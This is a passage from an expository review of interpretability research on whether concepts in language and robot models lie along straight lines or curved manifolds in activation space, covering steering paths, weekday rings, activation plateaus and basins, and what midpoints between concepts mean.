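The helix is an invented example, but the study found real cases where a straight line should work and where it should not in MolmoBot, an open robot-control model. The position of the robot's hand occupies three dimensions of the activation space, and straight paths through the room remain nearly straight there, so a straight line should work well. It should work less well for the distance to the target object. One direction encodes distances above 15 cm and levels off below that, while another, almost perpendicular to it, encodes the shorter distances. The two readings are roughly 40 and 15 at 40 cm, and 15 and 5 at 5 cm. Halfway along the straight line between these points, they would be 27.5 and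 10, a combination that no real distance produces.

The wrist's angle follows an open arc, so no single vector can advance it from every starting point. The researchers trained a small autoencoder to map the arc onto a circle, rotated the activation there and mapped the change back. But an edit along a path of the right shape can still have an unwanted effect. The robot turned its wrist the opposite way, by about a third of a degree for each degree of the edit. The edit had apparently changed the model's estimate of where the wrist was, and its next action compensated for the change.

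### When later layers ignore the curve

A straight line can leave the curve without doing harm if the rest of the network uses only the coordinate that the line changes correctly. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, found such a case in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They asked the model for the larger number in each of 2,000 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. At layer 13 the activations for the numbers lie on a curve, but replacing the component along a single direction with its value from another prompt strongly affected which number the model picked.

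The next steps are also largely linear. An attention head copies the first number to the position of the second and places it along a nearly perpendicular direction. The two numbers then act as coordinates on a plane:

$$x = v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2).$$

The functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ may space the numbers unevenly, but each number stays on its own line. Some neurons in the following layers compare the numbers within limited ranges, and others combine these local comparisons into one answer. When Hindupur and colleagues moved the activation around this plane, which spans only two of 3,584 dimensions, the answer changed as predicted. They limit the claim to comparison and accept that addition or cyclic concepts may depend on the curve. So the right path for a concept can depend on the task the model is performing.

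### Linear directions and tangents

*How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a local sign of whether a representation is linear. The tangent space at a point contains the directions of small steps that stay on the manifold. A concept represented as a direction $c$ with strength $a$ contributes $a\,c$ to the activation. Changing $a$ moves the activation along $c$, so the contribution lies in its own tangent space. If a concept is instead represented on a circle around the origin, its contribution points outwards from the centre, perpendicular to the tangent, which runs along the circle. Projecting an activation onto its tangent space should therefore keep the linear concepts and remove the circular ones.

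For a linear concept, a fixed direction $c$ stays tangent at every strength. On a circle of radius $r$, a straight step of length $s$ along the tangent ends about $s^2/2r$ off the circle for small $s$. A step of a tenth of the radius ends 0.5% of the radius off the circle, while a step as long as the radius ends 41% off.

Mackey and colleagues tested the projection on a small network they had trained to add numbers modulo 53, which it does with circles, and to reproduce a list of eight numbers, which it does linearly. Keeping only the tangent part of the activation preserved the network's ability to reproduce the list but reduced its accuracy on addition to chance. Keeping only the perpendicular part had the reverse effect.

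They then applied it to three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, using a linear readout that estimates which words an activation will promote. On four of six sets of test questions, the tangent part alone did at least as well as the whole activation. Arithmetic was the main exception. In OLMo-2 7B the perpendicular part did better than the whole activation, and in LLaMA-3.2 3B neither part was sufficient alone. These results suggest that much of what a model represents is close to linear, though a linear readout may be better at finding linear content.

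The method is a heuristic, and its result depends on where the origin is. Take a circle of radius 1 centred at (5, 0). At the point (5, 1) the tangent is horizontal, so projecting the activation onto it keeps almost all of the activation, even though the concept is circular. At (6, 0) the tangent is vertical and the projection keeps nothing.

### A test to run before choosing a path

Where a concept has known values between the two endpoints, a researcher can check the straight line before fitting any curve:

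1. Compute the centroid of each intermediate value from two random halves of the prompts. Half the distance between the two results estimates the error in the full centroid.
2. Measure how far each full centroid lies from the straight line between the endpoints, as a share of the line's length. This is more sensitive than the distance ratio and needs no geodesic. If the distances are no larger than the errors explain, use the straight line.
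3. Otherwise, run the model at waypoints on the straight line and on a broken line through the centroids, replacing the same part of the activation in both cases. Compare the outputs with the model's unsteered outputs for the intermediate values. If the straight line does as well, the later layers probably do not need the curve for this task.
4. If the broken line does better, fit a smooth curve and compare it with the broken line at points between the centroids, where the two differ.

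The third step requires no training. With 50 pairs of endpoints, nine waypoints, 16 prompts and two paths, it takes 14,400 runs through the later layers. The first two steps can't be used for a pair of personas, because nobody can list the values between them. The researcher can still compare the straight line with a path through real personas, but should score the replies both for coherence and for whether they progress from one persona to the other.

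## Do the points between two concepts mean anything to the model?

Between the seven weekday centroids, a fitted spline is only a guess, because it would be the same smooth loop even if the model never produced an activation there. Reading meaning into a path along the loop assumes that the points between centroids encode intermediate values. The point halfway from Monday to Tuesday, for instance, could represent midnight or doubt about which of the two days it is. In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues tested this assumption, which they named the continuous manifold assumption. They argue that supporting it requires showing both that natural inputs produce activations between the centroids and that moving an activation there changes the model's behaviour as an intermediate value would.

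Sensible output along the curve does not prove that the points between two concepts are meaningful to the model. In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) picked random points on a weekday spline and moved activations towards them while a model answered ordinary requests. They graded the text for fluency, for following the request, for mentioning weekdays and for covering all seven. The spline scored 1.93 out of 2 in Gemma-3-27B, more than any other method, and 1.71 in Llama 3.1 8B. But a point between Monday and Tuesday can get full marks when the model writes about Monday. In Llama, points scattered around the average weekday activation in a flat subspace scored slightly higher than the spline, at 1.75 to 1.81.

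### Seven low points on the weekday ring

Gupta and colleagues used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They fitted a ring to the activations at the weekday's name at layer 2 and changed the activation $a$ of a sentence about day $s$ to

$$a + \sigma(u) - c_s,$$

where $c_s$ is that day's centroid and $\sigma(u)$ is a point on the ring. This keeps whatever is particular to the sentence. They then measured the effect at the full stop, both at layer 28 and in the output probabilities. The next word after such a sentence is rarely a weekday (the seven names share 2.1% of the probability), so the task does not force the output into seven categories.

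Equal steps around the ring changed the output by very different amounts. The output hardly moved near a day and moved quickly between days, so the response looked like a staircase. This contrast grew from layer to layer. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response, in line with the earlier result of Wurgaft and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues found the same difference on that study's arithmetic questions when they compared steering the day in the question at layer 2 with steering the answer position at layer 28. Besides depth, these two cases differ in what the ring represents, which is the day in the question at layer 2, before the model has done the sum, and a nearly finished answer at layer 28.

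They also measured sensitivity directly, as how much a small change at layer 2 changes layer 28. On a grid covering the ring and the areas inside and around it, sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day. Regions of low sensitivity stretched inwards and outwards from the days like spokes. The table shows how many times more sensitive the models were between the days than at them.

| Model | Small changes along the ring | Towards or away from the centre | At right angles to the ring | All directions together |
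|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71 | 1.14 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.39 | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The large numbers in the first column mostly show the staircase again. The last column is better evidence that the days lie in calmer regions than the gaps between them do. In that column, the difference is 12% in Llama, 30% in Mistral and almost nothing in GPT-2 XL.

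Some unevenness is inevitable because the weekdays are separate words. Even in the toy model with seven fixed output directions, the output probabilities change 2.6 times as fast halfway between two days as they do at a day. Gupta and colleagues therefore removed the 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a space before it) from Llama's output distribution. The overall response became much smaller, but the seven peaks remained. The tokens whose scores followed the sevenfold pattern most closely were unrelated to weekdays, and their output vectors were no more similar to the weekday vectors than those of random tokens. So the weekday words amplify the pattern but do not fully explain it.

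### Plateaus and basins

Low sensitivity counts as evidence because natural activations tend to lie in regions where small changes have little effect, called activation plateaus. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, a June 2026 paper, measures the width of a plateau by rotating an activation, without changing its length, until the effect near the end of the network passes a threshold. The paper rotates activations at an early layer because plateaus are more pronounced when more layers lie between the change and the measurement.

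*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that, after the first layer, a path between two prompts' activations typically crosses only one boundary where the output changes sharply, although hundreds or thousands of the network's internal gates switch along it. The boundary separates stable regions, within which the output changes little. Networks with random weights have no such regions, and the boundaries become sharper with training and model size.

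Many small corrections can produce a sharp boundary. Suppose that each layer takes an activation that is a fraction $u$ of the way from Monday to Tuesday and moves it to

$$u - 0.05\sin(2\pi u).$$

After ten layers, an activation that started 40% of the way from one concept to the other is only 4% of the way, and one that started at 60% has reached 96%. If only one layer remains, the two end up at 37% and 63%. This would explain why steering has stepwise effects at layer 2 and smoother effects at layer 28.

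In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found signs of such corrections in several models. They drew a circle through two natural activations, sent points along it through a few layers, and measured how far neighbouring points spread apart. The spread was small around each activation and large between them, so each activation had its own basin, with a barrier in between. Artificial activations with similar statistics usually shared one basin. The height of the barrier distinguished natural pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

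They used the basins to steer Llama from English to Chinese. For each token, they chose the steering strength that placed the activation at the lowest point of the neighbouring basin. With this method, the most likely next token on English Wikipedia text was clearly non-Chinese 10.6% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the best fixed strength. On other web text, the figures were 6.6% and 8.2%. The gains are small, but the method needed no tuning, and the results suggest that a basin is a better target than a fixed distance along a line.

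A path between two basins can therefore give fluent output at every waypoint, because later layers move each waypoint towards one basin or the other. But most of these measurements compare unrelated tokens. Finlayson and colleagues expect very similar activations, such as those for the same word in slightly different contexts, to behave in a more complicated way. These activations may lie on a low-dimensional manifold, so a basin could contain a continuous curve. Gupta and colleagues say nobody yet knows what causes plateaus, or whether low sensitivity reliably marks natural activations.

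### Is there a time of day between Monday and Tuesday?

Engels and colleagues noticed that the weekdays in their circles sit at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbours. To see whether points in the gaps could represent anything, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". At layer 30, the early phrase lay more towards Sunday and the late one more towards Tuesday. They took this as a sign that the model can place intermediate times on the circle.

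Gupta and colleagues repeated the test with 22 clock times, in sentences of the form "It was 9 pm on Monday." In Llama, the direction in which these activations vary most encodes the hour, and the weekday ring lies in the next two directions. Almost all (99.8%) of the variation among the average activations for different hours is outside the plane of the ring. The remainder does shift the angle in the direction that Engels and colleagues reported, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the ring ran evenly through the week, a time eleven hours from noon should shift the angle by about 24 degrees. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted the angle about as much as the clock times did.

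A second experiment tested whether the model uses the angle to predict the time of day. Gupta and colleagues used prompts that ended just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and computed the average hour the model predicted. They then moved the activation at "Wednesday" up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. If the ring were continuous, this should shift the prediction by about 12 hours, but it shifted it by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally long move in the direction that separates late times from early ones, with its component along the ring removed, made the predicted hour 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore represents and uses the time of day, but almost entirely outside the ring.

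### Doubt and ordinary text

The gap between two days could instead represent uncertainty. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 prompts that favour one of two days to varying degrees, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." They read the activation at the full stop. For days two or three apart, the activations formed two clusters, one on each day's spoke. As the prompts favoured one day less strongly, the clusters moved towards the centre of the ring, not around it towards each other. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius. Five other ways of expressing doubt, including percentages, gave the same pattern.

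Averaging over all the prompts would have hidden this. If half of the prompts about Monday and Wednesday lie on Monday's spoke and half on Wednesday's, their mean points towards Tuesday, even though none of them mentions it. The evidence is weakest for neighbouring days, because their spokes are too close together to separate the clusters clearly. The result also suggests that natural activations occupy part of the ring's interior, which steering along the curve is meant to avoid.

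Finally, they looked for anything that might fill the gaps between days. They collected 49,678 excerpts of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used about a third to find the plane of the ring at layer 28 and examined the other 32,799. The gaps looked full at first, because activations for the same day were scattered over a typical distance of 0.65 ring radii, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days.

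Much of this scatter was unrelated to the weekday. For every excerpt, they replaced the last word with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven activations. This removes any shift that the preceding text causes equally for all seven days. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, and the activations formed seven clusters, one at each day. The text before a weekday had mostly shifted the whole ring without rotating it.

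This is strong evidence about the activation at a weekday's name, but separate states are more likely there because the model has just read one of seven words. In the same excerpts, the ring shrank to about a tenth of its size at later positions, where the day was mostly unreadable. A model might still represent weekdays continuously where it works out a time that no word has named. Weekdays are also a discrete concept, and Gupta and colleagues suggest colour as a fairer test of whether such curves can be continuous.

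### Beliefs with real values in between

Some concepts have real intermediate values, such as the mean of a list of numbers. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's prediction for the next one closely matched the bell curve's mean and spread. When the team varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations formed a smooth, bent curve. A list with a mean of 500 is as easy to write as one with a mean of 300, so researchers can compare a point on the path with activations that the model really produces.

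Sarfati and colleagues moved final-layer activations from a mean of 300 towards 700. On the straight line, the predicted mean passed through 500, but the prediction became much wider than it should be. Along a spline through the centroids, the standard deviation stayed close to 100. If the predictions were exact bell curves of equal width, moving in a straight line through the inputs to softmax would keep the width constant, as in the example of ages 20 and 40. The widening may occur because the model's predictions differ from bell curves in the tails, or because the normalisation just before softmax distorts the path.

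Since 500 was one of the values used to fit the spline, good behaviour there does not test the points between fitted values. Sarfati and colleagues came closer to testing those points when they trained a linear probe to recognise each mean and found that interpolating between the probes for 300 and 400 predicted the probe for 350. An independent reproduction confirmed the curve and the steering results. Its probes also changed smoothly with the mean, but the interpolated probes matched the trained ones much less well than in the paper, even with the original code. A more direct test would be to fit the spline without the centroid for 500 and measure how far the curve passes from that centroid.

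When the mean of the list jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the model's predicted mean adapted quickly, but its predicted spread first widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. The widening is reasonable, because a sudden jump makes the next number less certain. The model therefore did not follow the curve of constant spread. That curve is useful for steering because it shows how to change the mean without changing the spread, but it does not show how the model updates its predictions when the list changes.

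### Order without identity

A point off the curve can also have a definite effect. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, trained a one-layer attention model to read numbers from 1 to 1,000 and output the largest so far. The model's attention must select the largest number, and its readout must identify it.

The learned representations form a curve that is stretched along one direction $p$. Each number's vector splits into two parts, $E_i = a_i\,p + r_i$, where $a_i$ grows almost steadily with the number and $r_i$ is perpendicular to $p$. Attention compares inner products, so the advantage of the largest number $m$ over another number $k$, when the current number is $q$, is

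$$E_q\cdot(E_m-E_k) = (a_m-a_k)\,a_q + (r_m-r_k)\cdot r_q.$$

If the first term is larger in magnitude than the second, position along $p$ decides the comparison. The model needs the other part to name the number, because vectors along a single ray from the origin differ only in length, and a linear readout with no constant term would give the same number the top score for all of them.

The researchers then mixed the parts of two numbers. If we give 300 the order part of 700, the result represents no number and lies off the curve, but the model should treat it as larger than 500 and still call it 300. Swapping only the order part carried over the larger number's rank in 40% of the relevant cases and its name in under 1%. Swapping only the other part carried over the name in 92% of cases and the rank in under 3%. The 40% figure is low partly because the perpendicular parts interfere in close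 comparisons.

The meaning of a point between two numbers may therefore depend on the operation. In a comparison, a point between 300 and 301 could function as 300.5, but the readout can only produce a whole number. The experiment does not show how common this division is, because the model is deliberately minimal and replacing its inner products with distances removed the dominant order direction. The result fits the earlier finding that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compares two-digit numbers along a line although it represents them on a curve.

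### Halfway between love and Gödel's theorem

People have words for some of the states between love and hate, such as ambivalence and indifference, but none for what lies between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) use this second pair to ask whether models might have concepts that people lack. They accept that the existence of a midpoint means nothing by itself, because the formula for a straight line gives one for any two activations. The midpoint would become interesting if it lay in a stable region, later layers used it, and steering towards it had reproducible effects.

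They propose a research programme and do not report such an experiment. They ask researchers to compare the results with those from random directions and other activations of the same length, check that the text is not simply becoming less fluent, and repeat the test across prompts. Researchers should also look for effects on one set of data and confirm them on another, since anyone who searches enough midpoints will find something striking by chance.

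Even a reproducible effect may not show that the model has a concept at the midpoint. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) changed how much weight attention gives to a token, as if the token lasted for only part of a step. As they shrank all four copies of "apple" in a sentence, Llama 3 8B's count of the fruits mentioned went from 4 to 3, 2 and then 1. They also report that models treat an input halfway between two words as distinct from both, and they regard this as evidence that such inputs have meaning for the model. But a smooth function can respond in an orderly way to inputs absent from its training data, such as a quarter of a token, so one also needs to know whether the model ever produces such states itself.

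The weekday experiments suggest how to make the test stricter. Steering towards the midpoint at an early layer should reveal a region of low sensitivity around it, since a barrier would suggest that the midpoint is only a border between two other states. The outputs at the midpoint should also differ from a blend of the outputs at the two ends. Words that suit both ends can become more likely halfway along a straight line, as "the" did between Paris and Berlin, so a few sentences about contradiction or dependence, generated midway between love and Gödel's theorem, would not be enough to show that the midpoint has its own meaning. Midpoints between other unrelated pairs, a similar distance apart, should not have the same effect. Researchers could then search a large collection of text for passages whose activations fall near the midpoint, which would be the best clue to what it represents.
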